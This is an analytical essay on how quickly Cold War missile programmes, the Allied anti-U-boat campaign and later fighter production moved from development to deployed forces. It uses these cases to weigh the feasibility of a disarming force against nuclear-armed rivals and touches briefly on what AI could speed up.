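The average is about five years. A few missiles were ready earlier. Three Atlases went on alert in California in October 1959, ten months before the first full squadron, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day of the Atlas* (2009).

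Atlas was roughly on time by the experts' report of February 1954, which predicted a first capability in five to six years. It was more than a year late by the Air Force's plan of March 1954, which called for four missiles by mid-1958. In 1964 Air & Space Forces Magazine claimed that the programme had beaten its schedule, with the first squadron operational in little more than five years against an expert estimate of six to eight. The five-year figure fits the early missiles in California, but the first full squadron took more than six years.

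Making the missiles was faster than developing them. The Defense Department set Thor production at six a month, according to Neufeld's official Air Force history (1990). At that rate, building the 60 missiles for Britain would take ten months, while Thor took 21 months to get from contract to first fully successful flight. The Air Force waited 79 months for its first Titan I squadron, then received all 54 launchers before the end of 1962, according to the U.S. Space Force. The later squadrons followed quickly partly because factories and construction crews had been working on them for years.

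These were also small forces. Output mattered more for Minuteman and Polaris, which were much larger programmes. Nearly three years after the first Minuteman squadron entered service, the missiles were at four bases.

In the earlier example of a country that triples its output every year, building 20,000 sensors takes 34 months. Adding 60 months of development would raise the total to 94. Halving the development time would save 30 months, whereas quadrupling output each year instead of tripling it would save only five.

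### How concurrency worked

The Air Force built factories and bases before it finished testing. It began in March 1954 by relaxing Atlas's performance requirements so that engineers could work with technology they mostly understood.

In October 1955, while Convair was building Atlas, the Air Force gave the Glenn L. Martin Company a contract for Titan as an alternative. Trevor Gardner, the Air Force's research chief, argued that developing both missiles would insure against failure and that competition would save time. The two programmes soon depended on each other. When officials considered dropping Titan in 1956 to save money, General Bernard Schriever, who ran the missile programme, warned that this might delay Atlas because the two shared subsystem tests.

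Teams designed the engines, guidance, warhead and ground equipment at the same time, and each had to be ready for flight tests on a fixed date, sometimes years ahead. A late change in one part could force changes in all the others. If a fuel pump vibrated more than its specification allowed, engineers might have to redesign the engine, the missile's structure and even the warhead. Ford had faced a similar problem with design changes at Willow Run, but its bomber had flown before the factory opened.

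Production and construction also started early. Convair began making Atlas parts in February 1955, 28 months before the first launch. Work on the California launch site started a month before that launch, and the Air Force chose its first full Atlas base four months before any Atlas flew successfully. Builders broke ground for the Minuteman silos in Montana one month after the missile's first flight.

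Thor's dates give a rough idea of the time saved. The Air Force received orders to deploy it in November 1957 and handed over the first squadron 19 months later, but flight testing continued until December 1959. If those 19 months had begun only after testing ended, the first squadron would have been ready in July 1961, about two years later than it was.

The Air Force put many improvements into later squadrons instead of delaying the first ones. From the fifth squadron on, Atlas had a guidance system that did not rely on radio signals from the ground. Its launchers could also withstand some blast pressure, and later launchers could withstand four times as much. The Air Force therefore had to maintain several versions of the same missile and its bases.

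### How the Navy brought Polaris forward

The Navy originally planned to put the Army's liquid-fuelled Jupiter missile to sea, with a submarine version ready for evaluation in January 1965. It also studied a solid-fuelled version, but each missile would have weighed about 160,000 pounds, and an 8,500-ton submarine could have carried only four. *SLBM*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, describes how the physicist Edward Teller changed the plan at a summer study in 1956. Teller asked why the Navy was designing a 1965 weapon with 1958 technology, and predicted that warheads would soon be much lighter. Lighter warheads, together with better fuel and guidance, could reduce the missile's weight to about 30,000 pounds.

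The Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for the warheads, endorsed the forecast that September. In December the Navy abandoned Jupiter and committed to Polaris, a missile whose warhead did not yet exist. The submarine *George Washington* left on the first Polaris patrol in November 1960 with 16 missiles, according to FAS's *Polaris A1*. That was more than four years before the Jupiter version was due for evaluation.

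To meet that date, the Navy accepted a shorter range than its goal of 1,500 nautical miles. The first version, the A1, could fly about 1,200 according to Nuclear Companion, or closer to 1,000 according to FAS.

The submarine was a compromise too. When the Navy sped up the Polaris programme in late 1957, the first boat of the new class it was designing for the missile could not have entered service before 1961. The Navy instead took the plans of an existing attack submarine, divided them in the middle and inserted a missile compartment (Naval Gazing, 2021). Shipbuilders appear to have cut apart the *Scorpion*, which they had started building that November, to make the *George Washington*.

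Better missiles followed in stages. The A3 had a range of 2,500 miles, 1,000 more than the A2, so submarines could hide in a much larger area of ocean. Time's *The New Improved Polaris* reports that a manager at Lockheed, the main contractor, estimated that only 10 percent of the A3's components came from the A2. The A3 was therefore nearly a new missile, but the Navy could fit it into submarines it already had.

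### Political protection and management methods

Polaris became famous for the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT), a method of charting thousands of tasks to find those that could delay the whole project. Air & Space Forces Magazine praised PERT in 1964 for predicting critical problems long before they occurred.

In *The Polaris System Development*, Sapolsky (1972) argues that PERT served as much to keep outsiders from interfering as to manage the work. The Special Projects Office, which ran Polaris for the Navy, impressed visitors with its computers and coloured charts. In a passage that Laufer (2014) quotes, Sapolsky concludes that it didn't matter whether parts of the management system worked or even existed, because people believed in them long enough for the office to win the money and priority it sought and keep the auditors away.

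The Air Force's experience also suggests that protecting the missile programs mattered. In 1955 it cut the number of authorities reviewing its missile plans from 42 to 10, but the programs had less reliable protection from budget cuts. In 1956 the Air Force secretary demanded savings, and Schriever's staff cut their budget estimate by a fifth, removed 40 Atlas missiles from the plan and spread Titan's schedule over several more years. In August 1957 President Eisenhower approved a lower priority for Titan and a suspension of Thor production. The government reversed course after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik that October.

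Titan I, which suffered most from these decisions, took the longest of the five missiles. One case is not enough to separate the effects of low priority and a difficult design, but it suggests that the intervals in the table include political delays as well as engineering time. The U.S. Naval Institute's *People Create High Velocity Outcomes* credits the missiles' rapid development to talented scientists, officers and leaders more than to any process.

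If Sapolsky is right, a similar programme today would benefit more from a government willing to protect its budget than from better planning software. AI that did the engineering itself could help much more than planning software.

### What the hurry cost

Many early launches failed, including Thor's first three and Atlas's first two. Polaris failed at least five times before its first fully successful flight in April 1959, according to *Lockheed UGM-27 Polaris*. Five Atlas missiles in a row were lost about six months before Atlas was due to enter service. By 1964, a little over 60 percent of all American ICBM firings had succeeded.

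Missiles already in service also had problems. The Special Projects Office (1963) discussed test firings from Polaris submarines at a meeting that March. The *George Washington* had fired four missiles, and two had clearly succeeded. Only one of the next submarine's four missiles succeeded, and firing them all took more than 24 hours, partly because of trouble at the test range.

Engineers found that propellant was separating from the missile casings and that rubber parts were deteriorating. The Navy recalled the A1 missiles in stages to X-ray and recheck them. A third submarine then fired three rechecked missiles, two of them successfully. The three submarines together had five successes in 11 firings, and the office hoped to raise the A1's reliability to at least 50 percent. Faults in the Polaris warhead, especially in its arming and safety mechanism, also forced the Navy to recall large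 numbers of missiles for modification.

The first versions did not stay in service long. The Navy retired the A1 in October 1965, less than five years after its first patrol, and refitted the first five submarines for the A3. By the end of 1965 the Air Force had also retired Atlas and Titan I, according to the U.S. Space Force. Titan I had taken 79 months to reach service and was in service for at most 44. Atlas had some 40,000 parts, and its delicate electronics overburdened its maintenance crews.

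One official inquiry still judged that "concurrency has saved a great deal of time" and that the results justified it. The government feared a Soviet lead in missiles, so an unreliable weapon in 1960 may well have been worth more to it than a good one in 1963.

### Why unreliable weapons cost a disarming force more

At the *6th Joint Military-Industry Guided Missile Reliability Symposium* (1960), one speaker defined a missile's overall reliability as the chance that, after the order to fire, it launches and its warhead explodes as designed on the target. Every step has to work, so if there are five steps and each succeeds 90 percent of the time, the missile succeeds only 59 percent of the time.

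A deterrent can work even with unreliable missiles, because an attacker could not safely assume that they would all fail. If each of a submarine's 16 missiles worked half the time, independently of the others, eight would work on average, and the chance of at least four working would be about 99 percent.

A disarming force has much less room for failure. Suppose it has to destroy 200 launchers and wants fewer than one to survive on average. If each weapon works with probability R and k weapons are assigned to each launcher, the expected number of survivors is

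200 × (1 − R)^k

The table gives the smallest k that meets the goal and the number of consecutive successful tests needed to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a weapon's reliability is at least R. That number is ln 0.05 / ln R, rounded up. The last column assumes the pace of the Atlas D flight tests in 1959, when the Air Force flew 15 missiles in about eight and a half months.

| Reliability of each weapon | Weapons per launcher | Weapons in total | Successful tests needed | Time at the Atlas D pace |
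|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 1,600 | 5 | 3 months |
| 90% | 3 | 600 | 29 | 17 months |
| 99% | 2 | 400 | 299 | 14 years |

A country that cut its testing short could try to compensate by building more weapons. It would need almost three times as many with 50 percent reliability as with 90 percent. Even then, the chance of at least one launcher surviving would be about 54 percent.

Extra weapons help only if their failures are independent. If every weapon had the same hidden defect, as many Polaris warheads did, eight might fail as easily as one. A country that produced at full speed before it finished testing could fill its stock with defective weapons, then have to choose between recalling them and attacking with a force it could not trust. Developing and producing at the same time therefore suits a deterrent better than a disarming force, because the first weapons produced can deter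 a rival long before they are reliable enough to disarm one.

### Whether simulation can replace tests

Simulation and automated testing might shorten the cycle. Computers already helped in the 1950s, when engineers used them to revise schedules and do some of the detailed design of engines and structures.

Nuclear warheads provide stronger evidence. In the 1980s American weapon designers argued that computer models could not replace nuclear tests for keeping warheads reliable. Yet the United States conducted no nuclear tests for more than three decades after 1992, and relied on simulation, inspection and non-nuclear experiments to keep its warheads in service. However, the models drew on about a thousand earlier nuclear tests, and most of the warheads were designs that had already been tested, while a new kind of weapon would have no test record.

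Detailed digital models helped Boeing and Saab fly the T-7A, a recent American training jet, about three years after starting work. But by 2023 the Air Force had pushed back the jet's entry into service from 2024 to 2027, partly because of problems with the escape system.

Automated testing should help most with weapons cheap enough to use up in large numbers. A drone manufacturer could fly 299 test flights in a few days and correct any faults before increasing production. Firing a complex interceptor 299 times would be a serious expense, however quickly AI analysed the results. For the PAC-3 MSE, that many firings would use up almost half of a year's output at the 2025 production rate.

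## The Battle of the Atlantic: from new equipment to a working force

The missile programmes of the 1950s each had to produce one new weapon, but a force for destroying hidden submarines would also need sensors, aircraft, ships and trained crews that could work together. The closest wartime precedent is the Allied campaign against German submarines, or U-boats, between 1941 and 1943. The Allies had most of the equipment they needed well before they had a force that could defeat the U-boats.

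Britain depended on merchant ships for food, fuel and weapons, and many of them crossed the Atlantic in convoys escorted by warships. U-boats attacked the convoys in groups called wolf packs. The U-boats were slow underwater, so they chased convoys mostly on the surface, and an aircraft could make them lose a convoy just by forcing them to dive. From mid-1942 the U-boats concentrated in the "air gap", an area south of Greenland beyond the range of most land-based aircraft.

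### The turn in spring 1943

U-boats sank 116 ships in November 1942, when the tonnage they sank reached its highest monthly total of the war. Most of the figures below come from two chapters of a US Navy study, *Large Wolf Packs Battle North Atlantic Convoys* and *Aircraft Defeat U-Boats Attempted Come-Back and Force Adoption of Maximum Submergence*. The U-boat losses for March and April come from the Royal Navy (2021). Those for January and February are a four-month average from Fisher's *Numbers are Essential*. Sinkings are worldwide.

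| Month, 1943 | Ships sunk by U-boats | Gross tons | U-boats at sea in the Atlantic | U-boats sunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 35 | 203,000 | over 100 | about 14 |
| February | 63 | 359,000 | over 100 | about 14 |
| March | 107 | 627,000 | over 100 | 12 |
| April | 56 | 328,000 | over 100 | 15 |
| May | 50 | 265,000 | 120, falling to 85 | 44 |
| June | 20 | 96,000 | about 85 | 19 |
| July | 44 | 244,000 | 85 | 46 |
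| August | 15 | 87,000 | 60 | 25 |
| September | 20 | 119,000 | 50 | 10 |
| October | 20 | 97,000 | 75 | 27 |

In March, U-boats sank about nine ships for every U-boat the Allies destroyed, but in May they sank only about one. On the main North Atlantic convoy routes, U-boats sank about 5 percent of the ships in March and none of the 850 that crossed in June. Germany was commissioning about 20 U-boats a month, enough to replace its losses early in the year but not those of May. On May 24 it ordered its U-boats to leave the North Atlantic.

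By then the Allies were building ships faster than they lost them. From October 1942 to June 1943 their yards, including those making Liberty ships, completed about 1,026,000 gross tons a month, while losses from all causes averaged 491,000. But more ships did not make the crossing safer, and sinkings still threatened British imports and preparations for invading France.

### How long the equipment took

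The delays differed between types of equipment, and even between users of the same equipment.

| Equipment | Starting point | Wide use in the campaign | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-cm radar on British escorts | Invention, spring 1940 | Early 1942 | About 2 years |
| 10-cm radar on patrol aircraft | Invention, spring 1940 | February–March 1943 | Almost 3 years |
| Very-long-range aircraft | First delivery, June 1941 | May 1943 | 23 months |
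| Escort carriers | First success, late 1941 | March–April 1943 | About 15 months |

The radar depended on the strapped magnetron, a British invention that produced enough power at a wavelength of about 10 centimetres. Patrol aircraft got the radar late partly because the Royal Air Force gave its bombers priority, according to Goette (2005) in *Britain and the Delay in Closing the Mid-Atlantic "Air Gap"*.

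Escorts could also locate U-boats by taking bearings on their radio signals, a technique called high-frequency direction finding (HF/DF). Fisher writes that British escorts carried both HF/DF and 10-cm radar as standard from early 1942. But the Canadian escorts of convoy SC 107 had neither in November 1942, when U-boats sank 15 of the convoy's ships.

Very-long-range aircraft were mostly modified Liberators, the same American B-24 bombers that Ford built at Willow Run. Coastal Command, the part of the RAF that patrolled the sea, received its first Liberators in June 1941 and had nine in service by the end of September. It then got few replacements. Another 32 arrived between July and September 1942, but they were a later model with a shorter range. Coastal Command used them over the Bay of Biscay, which U-boats crossed on the way to and from their French bases.

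On November 4, 1942, Philip Joubert, the head of Coastal Command, told a cabinet committee that 40 very-long-range Liberators could close the air gap. The committee soon ordered 33 Liberators that the command already had to be converted. Workers had to fit extra fuel tanks, install radar and remove 2,000 pounds of guns and other equipment. They also had to correct poor work on tail turrets from the Fort Worth factory, and the company converting the planes had other urgent jobs. The plan called for 17 conversions by the end of January. By February 5 only two were in service, and their conversions had taken 53 and 25 days.

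By mid-May, 41 very-long-range Liberators were covering the gap, about 0.2 percent of the 19,203 Liberators that American factories eventually built. Planners had raised their estimate of the number needed to 80 in January 1943 and 260 in March, according to Bell (2024), in *The Battle of the Atlantic, the "Air Gap," and the Delay*. Escort carriers, small aircraft carriers that sailed with convoys, helped to cover the gap, so fewer Liberators were needed.

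The carriers had also been available earlier. HMS *Audacity* proved their value on the route to Gibraltar in late 1941. The Royal Navy had four by October 1942, but assigned three to the landings in North Africa and one to convoys bound for Russia.

Even a minor component could hold back the whole force. Until October 1942, Coastal Command's depth charges exploded too deep to destroy a U-boat that was on the surface or just starting to dive.

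### Why more ships and aircraft were not enough

Fisher argues that numbers explain the sudden change in spring 1943. The British groups escorting convoys SC 122 and HX 229 in March had the latest equipment and presumably good training. U-boats still sank more than 20 of the convoys' ships, and the surface escorts sank none of the attackers.

Over the next two months, the close escorts on the North Atlantic routes grew from about 75 to 95 ships, and Coastal Command's very-long-range Liberators increased from 18 to 35. Six support groups, three of them with escort carriers, also became available to reinforce whichever convoy was in danger. Fisher estimates that the naval force grew by 70 to 90 percent.

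Most of this increase came from moving ships from other routes. The total number of Allied ocean escorts rose by only about 27 percent in nine months, from 745 to 950. Britain suspended its Arctic convoys to the Soviet Union, which freed 15 destroyers, and the Allies reduced the escorts for North Africa.

Extra ships helped much less if their crews had not trained together. In February, convoy SC 118 had up to 12 warships, twice the usual number, but lost 13 merchant ships. Stephen Roskill's chapter *The Battle of the Atlantic*, in the British official history, explains that the reinforcements had not trained with the escort group. Admiral Max Horton, who commanded the British side of the campaign, insisted that convoys were safe only if their escorts had trained as a group, and that "mere numbers" could not protect them.

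In a letter of March 23, which Fisher quotes, Horton complained of "too few ships, all too hard worked with no time for training". His complaint suggests that more ships could improve training by giving crews time away from convoy duty, though perhaps not quickly enough to explain much of the change by May.

The escorts' success in the battle for convoy ONS 5 in early May also depended on several advantages at once. U-boats sank 12 ships in about a day. Then fog came down and the sea grew calm, so the U-boats' lookouts could see little while the escorts' radar worked well. With help from a support group, the escorts sank five U-boats on May 6.

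Codebreaking alone had not prevented the disaster in March. The Allies had been reading the U-boats' coded messages since December 1942, with some interruptions, while the Germans had good intelligence about Allied convoys. By spring there were too many U-boats in the North Atlantic for convoys to steer around them all. The Allies could still learn from the decoded messages which convoys were in most danger, and this became much more useful once they had support groups and aircraft to send.

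Scientists also found ways to get more from the same equipment, in what became known as operational research. A team under Patrick Blackett found that a U-boat's chance of getting through the escorts depended on how many there were for each mile of the convoy's perimeter. If ships keep the same spacing, a convoy's area grows in proportion to the number of ships, N, but its perimeter grows only with the square root of N. For E escorts,

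escorts per mile of perimeter ∝ E / √N

A convoy of 60 ships with 12 escorts has about 41 percent more escorts per mile of perimeter than a convoy of 30 ships with six, although both have one escort for every five ships. Combining two small convoys could therefore strengthen their protection without using any more warships.

Blackett also concluded that aircraft would find more U-boats around convoys than in the Bay of Biscay. Figures in the US Navy study support this. Aircraft over the bay made about 11 sightings per 1,000 flying hours between February and July 1943. The 54 flights defending convoys SC 122 and HX 229 made 32 sightings. Even if every flight had lasted 14 hours, about the maximum for a Liberator, the rate would be 42 sightings per 1,000 hours. The comparison favours convoy patrols because an exceptionally large pack was attacking these two convoys. Goette credits Blackett's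 reports with persuading the head of the RAF to convert all 90 new Liberators the service was due to receive.

### Production or allocation

Several historians argue that the Allies could have closed the air gap before May 1943 with equipment they already had. The thesis *Closing the Greenland-Iceland Atlantic Air-Gap* also concludes that enough Liberators were available earlier. The main dispute is about who was responsible for using them elsewhere.

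Goette mainly blames Prime Minister Winston Churchill and the RAF leaders who put bombing Germany first. They repeatedly refused requests for long-range aircraft in 1942, and Churchill still wrote on October 24 that bombing should remain the top priority. Defence-in-Depth's *The Admiralty, the Air Ministry and the Battle of the Atlantic, 1940-43* (2014) also blames the RAF's "ideological fixation" for needlessly prolonging the campaign.

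Bell (2016), in *Did Churchill Prolong the Battle of the Atlantic?*, points out that the Liberators that eventually closed the gap did not have to come from the bomber force. The RAF considered them unsuitable for bombing Germany at night because their exhaust flames made them easy targets. Most were already with Coastal Command, and Churchill supported their conversion as soon as the committee proposed it.

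Bell's 2024 article spreads the blame among the Allies. A Canadian officer had suggested flying Liberators from Newfoundland in July 1941, and Canada had experienced crews ready to fly them. But the British doubted Canadian efficiency, the US Army Air Forces wanted their Liberators for bombing, and the US Navy had sent its own to the Pacific. In April 1943 the RAF had about 45 very-long-range aircraft, slightly more than Joubert had asked for, but a large gap remained because too few aircraft were flying from the Canadian side.

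Bell's explanation fits the history of these particular aircraft better. Goette also criticizes Coastal Command and the Admiralty for sending Liberators to the Bay of Biscay, while Bell accepts that Churchill kept Coastal Command short of aircraft in general. Both attribute the delay more to allocation than to production.

It is less clear how much time better choices would have saved. Roskill thought the Allies could have won up to six months earlier, and Fisher thinks they could have won in autumn 1942. However, the conversion order of November 1942 took six months to produce a sufficient force. On September 1, British and Canadian officials had discussed extending the Liberators' range. If work had started then and gone at the same pace, the aircraft would have been ready in early March, about two and a half months sooner. Saving six months would have required faster conversion or earlier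 use of the escort carriers.

Building aircraft faster would probably have done little to close the gap sooner. If AI had been available, it would have helped more by speeding up the conversions or by persuading the services to use their aircraft differently.

### How the Germans adapted

In October 1942, U-boats began using a receiver that detected the older, longer-wavelength radar, giving them time to dive. U-boat sightings by aircraft in the Bay of Biscay fell from nine to four per 1,000 flying hours. Over the next four months, air attacks there are thought to have sunk no U-boats.

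The receiver could not detect 10-cm radar, so sightings rose again when patrol aircraft began using that radar early in 1943. According to the US Navy study, the Germans did not understand why and investigated other explanations, such as infrared detection. Yet Goette writes that they had already recovered a 10-cm set from a bomber shot down over Germany.

U-boats returned to the North Atlantic in September 1943 with torpedoes that homed in on the sound of a ship. In the first battle they sank three escorts and six merchant ships, and lost three of their own. By the end of October the Allies had a noise-making decoy that ships could tow. That month U-boats sank only three merchant ships from the North Atlantic convoys, while the Allies sank 22 U-boats in the area.

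From November, U-boats stayed underwater all day. The Allies sank only seven U-boats in December, but U-boats sank no ships on the North Atlantic convoy routes. Hiding made them much less useful for attacking ships. Nuclear deterrent submarines lose much less effectiveness by hiding, because they mainly have to survive.

### The Type XXI submarine

Germany's more ambitious response, begun in 1943, was the Type XXI, a submarine that traded surface speed for greater speed and depth underwater. Admiral Karl Dönitz, the head of the navy, gave up control of its production to Albert Speer's armaments ministry, hoping to get submarines sooner, according to NavWeaps, a naval history website.

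German industry built each submarine hull in eight sections at separate sites for later assembly. The government ordered 360 submarines without first testing the design, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website. Dönitz expected 152 by the end of October 1944. Shipyards had completed 118 when the war ended the following May, but Weapons and Warfare counts only four as ready for combat.

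The programme reached 78 percent of its October output target about six months late, but only about 3 percent of the completed submarines were ready to fight. Two of them, U-2511 and U-3008, never fired a torpedo in combat, according to The National Interest's *The Strange Tale of Nazi Germany's Super Submarines*.

American engineers who studied the submarines after the war found both promising ideas and shortcomings in the design. *Former German Submarines* (Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, 1946) attributes the shortcomings to the Germans' starting construction before they had fully worked out the design. Jones (*Innovation for Its Own Sake*, 2014) considers the programme more rational than its reputation as a wishful "wonder weapon" suggests, because Germany's existing U-boats could no longer attack convoys without heavy losses and a normal period of testing would have further delayed their replacement.

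The Allies needed six months to assemble enough converted Liberators, while Germany worked on the Type XXI for about two years and got almost no patrols from it. This is only partly because the Allies had the easier task of improving an aircraft that already worked.

### Why disabling every submarine at once is harder

In May 1943 the Allies sank 38 U-boats in the Atlantic, about a third of the peak number at sea there that month. If they had kept sinking the same share of the remaining U-boats each month, and no new ones had arrived, they would have needed more than 12 months to reduce 120 to fewer than one, a reduction that a disarming attack would have to achieve almost at once.

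If an attacker had an independent 90 percent chance of destroying each of a rival's ten submarines at sea, its chance of destroying all ten would be only about 35 percent. The Allies' chance of destroying a U-boat was far below 90 percent, even in the Bay of Biscay, where they knew U-boats had to pass. Between February and July 1943, their aircraft sighted about 60 percent of U-boat crossings there, averaging about 61 sightings but only about five sinkings a month.

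U-boats were also easier to find than a submarine that only tries to hide. They had to surface to recharge their batteries and approach convoys to attack them. They also used their radios heavily once they had found a target, making 108 transmissions in 72 hours during the battle for convoy SC 118. A nuclear-powered missile submarine can stay underwater for months, far from other ships, and rarely needs to transmit.

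The Allies could protect a convoy by forcing U-boats to dive, without having to sink every one. Germany still had about 400 U-boats when it abandoned the North Atlantic routes. The Allies also had years to learn from failed attacks and correct faults in their equipment. By contrast, a state that tried to disarm a nuclear rival but missed one submarine might face retaliation before it could try again.

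## Why peak weapon output has fallen since 1945

In 1944 American factories built about 41 heavy bombers a day. The B-1B programme of the 1980s produced 100 bombers in total, less than three days' output at the 1944 rate. If output fell because modern weapons are harder to build, a new buildup would face the same obstacle. But governments may have wanted fewer weapons, in which case the fall is weak evidence of what factories could do.

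### How far output has fallen

The record is clearest for fighters. In the table, the figures for 1975 to 2005 come from *Bigger Budgets = Fewer Planes* (2008), and the plan for 2025 comes from CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law*. The 1944 figure is for deliveries, while the others are for planes bought in each year's budget.

| Year | American fighters | Fall since 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| 1944 | 38,895 | – |
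| 1975 | 193 | 200-fold |
| 1985 | 300 | 130-fold |
| 1995 | 24 | 1,600-fold |
| 2005 | 66 | 590-fold |
| 2025 (planned) | 86 | 450-fold |

The 1950s fall in between. The Air Force bought more than 12,000 aircraft of all types from 1952 to 1956, about 2,400 a year. That total was more than it bought in the following 55 years, according to Ruehrmund and Bowie's *Arsenal of Airpower* (2018).

Counting planes exaggerates the fall, because fighters have become heavier. Johnstone (2022), in *Augustine's Law*, fits trend lines to the costs of 23 American jets. These trend lines imply that a typical fighter became three to four times as heavy between 1949 and 2019. If the fighters of 1944 weighed about as much as the early jets, output by weight has fallen roughly 100- to 140-fold.

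Some of the decline occurred because the government bought fewer aircraft after the Cold War ended, not because of changes in design. The US Air Force bought an average of 201 fighter and attack aircraft a year from 1985 to 1991, but only 16 a year over the next decade (Mehuron 2002, *How USAF's Fighter Force Got Old*). It put no new generation of fighter into service in those years.

### Augustine's law

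In 1979 Norman Augustine, a former senior Army official, noticed that the price of a tactical aircraft had roughly quadrupled every ten years since 1910. The prices of ships and tanks were doubling every ten years. He calculated, partly as a joke, that by 2054 "the entire defense budget will purchase just one aircraft".

Augustine did not adjust for inflation or for the number of planes built. Johnstone adjusts for both by comparing the cost of the 100th plane of each model in 2018 dollars. He also estimates what a fighter of each generation would cost if it weighed 30,000 pounds. The performance scores in the table combine speed, range, payload and other qualities, and come from a 1980 study by the company TASC. The last column is the score multiplied by the production rate of a typical model when its 100th plane was delivered.

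| Jet generation | Average year in service | Planes a year | Cost at 30,000 lb | Performance score | Planes × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1950 | 510 | $12.0m | 3.9 | 1,990 |
| Second | 1957 | 125 | $21.2m | 9.6 | 1,200 |
| Third | 1965 | 110 | $27.4m | 13.4 | 1,470 |
| Fourth | 1977 | 78 | $50.7m | 20.2 | 1,580 |
| "4.5" | 1999 | 39 | $80.3m | – | – |
| Fifth | 2011 | 33 | $113.2m | – | – |

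At a constant weight, the real cost of a fighter rose by about 5.5 percent a year between the first and fourth generations, but by only 2.4 percent a year between the fourth and fifth. On Augustine's trend, a fighter would have cost $6.2 billion by 2019, but the actual price was about $146 million.

CSIS concludes that fighter prices have continued to grow rapidly, citing an average F-35 price of $140 million in 2016 and an official estimate of $300 million for its successor. Prices have kept rising, but those figures are far below Augustine's trend.

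Even the slower growth rules out a return to the numbers of 1944. If the United States had spent its whole 2019 defence budget of $689 billion on fighters at $146 million each, it would have bought about 4,700, an eighth of the 1944 output. Mass production would lower the price, but even at half the price the same budget would buy only a quarter of the 1944 output.

### Why each aircraft costs more

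Small orders are a common explanation for the fall, because they spread fixed costs over fewer planes and give workers less practice. On an 80 percent learning curve, building a tenth as many planes roughly doubles the labour needed for the last plane.

But comparing the 100th plane of each model removes most of the effect of practice, and Johnstone still finds a ninefold increase at constant weight. Jacques Gansler, a former Pentagon official, also found in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Dangerous Dive in Aircraft Production* (1986) that fighter costs were still rising by about 7 percent a year after he removed the effects of inflation and smaller orders. Lower annual production rates may explain some of the remaining increase, but Johnstone suspects that high prices led to small orders more than the reverse.

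*Why Has the Cost of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Risen?* (2008), a study by the research organization RAND, separated costs that the armed forces cannot control, such as wages and materials, from those that result from what they ask for. Erwin reported in *National Defense* that labour costs had risen only slightly faster than inflation, as had the costs of most materials apart from specialty metals and electronics. RAND attributed the rise in aircraft costs partly to demands for stealth and lower weight, and to regulations that protect American industry, the environment and workers' health.

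More demanding designs also produced better aircraft. By TASC's scores, a fourth-generation fighter was worth about five from the first generation. Weighted by these scores, the output of a typical model fell by only about a fifth between those generations, although the number of planes fell by 85 percent. Gansler estimated that performance had improved by 5 to 6 percent a year, nearly as fast as costs had risen. He was a vice-president of TASC, so his estimate is not fully independent support for its scores. He also warned that the last few percent of performance often added 30 to 50 percent to the price.

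Some of the increase was probably avoidable. Johnstone finds that the price per pound of commercial airliners rose by 2.0 to 2.4 percent a year after inflation, about half the rate for fighters. Airlines watch costs closely, so this suggests that aircraft still become more expensive when buyers try to prevent it, but more slowly. SpaceX provides stronger evidence of waste. It spent about $400 million developing its first two rockets, according to CSIS, while a government cost model predicted that the second alone would cost almost $4 billion under normal NASA management.

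CSIS also blames mergers among defence companies and contracts that reimburse whatever a company spends, but it does not estimate how much either contributes. Taylor-Kale notes in *America's Arsenal Problem* that small firms are especially vulnerable when demand fluctuates, so the loss of suppliers is partly a result of small orders. Losing suppliers may slow a surge more than it raises the price of a plane in peacetime.

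Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of engineering and administration, but complex aircraft would still be hard to build. Younossi, Kennedy and Graser (2001), in *Military Airframe Costs*, expected better manufacturing methods to reduce airframe costs but thought growing complexity might offset the savings.

### Longer service and fewer replacements

An air force that keeps its planes longer needs fewer new ones. If a fleet has N planes and each serves for L years, keeping the fleet at the same size takes

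N / L new planes a year

The US Air Force and its reserves had 9,353 fighter and attack aircraft in 1956. Ruehrmund and Bowie write that fighters of the 1950s typically served for five years or less, while modern ones can serve for 30 or more. Replacing the 1956 fleet every five years would take about 1,870 planes a year, while replacing it every 30 years would take about 310. Longer service lives could therefore cut output to a sixth even if the fleet stayed the same size.

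The fleet shrank as well. The Air Force had about 26,000 aircraft of all kinds in 1956, and has had roughly 6,500 aircraft and long-range missiles since the early 1990s. Better reliability may make a plane more expensive to build, but it also meant fewer crashes, so the Air Force had to buy fewer replacements.

None of this limits a surge in production. A country that wants 5,000 new aircraft within three years has to build all 5,000, however long they last.

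### How many targets a year's output could destroy

Greater accuracy reduced the number of aircraft needed even more than longer service did. Hallion's *Precision Guided Munitions and the New Era of Warfare* gives calculated figures for a 90 percent chance of hitting a 60-by-100-foot target with unguided 2,000-pound bombs. The typical miss is the distance from the aim point within which half the bombs would land.

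| War | Typical miss | Bombs | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 3,300 feet | 9,070 | 3,024 |
| Korea | 1,000 feet | 1,100 | 550 |
| Vietnam | 400 feet | 176 | 44 |

The number of bombs needed rises roughly with the square of the typical miss distance, because the bombs spread over an area. Cutting that distance from 1,000 to 400 feet, a factor of 2.5, reduces the bombs needed by a factor of 6.25.

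Guided bombs also made existing aircraft more effective. *To Bomb a Bridge* (Mehuron, 2001) reports that the F-4D needed about 200 tons of bombs to destroy a bridge in 1965, but only 12.5 tons in 1972, when it carried laser-guided bombs.

Hallion's comparison of two wars can be used to convert a year's aircraft production into the number of targets those aircraft could hit. In the Second World War, 108 B-17 bombers had to drop 648 bombs for a 96 percent chance of hitting a German power plant twice. In the 1991 Gulf War, one aircraft with two laser-guided bombs could expect the same result. The table assumes that every aircraft built in a year flies once and that none is shot down.

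| Year's output | Aircraft per power plant | Power plants attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 15,173 heavy bombers, 1944 | 108 | 140 |
| 300 fighters, 1985 | 1 | 300 |
| 86 fighters, 2025 | 1 | 86 |

The number of aircraft fell 176-fold between 1944 and 2025, but the number of power plants they could attack fell by only about 40 percent. The 1985 figure is a high estimate, because many of that year's fighters may not have been equipped for laser-guided bombs.

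A power plant is also an ideal target for this comparison, because it is large and does not move. Greater accuracy does not help an attacker who cannot find the target. An aircraft searching for a mobile missile launcher can cover only one area at a time, so the number of aircraft still matters for a disarming force, which would have to search for its targets.

### Drones in Ukraine

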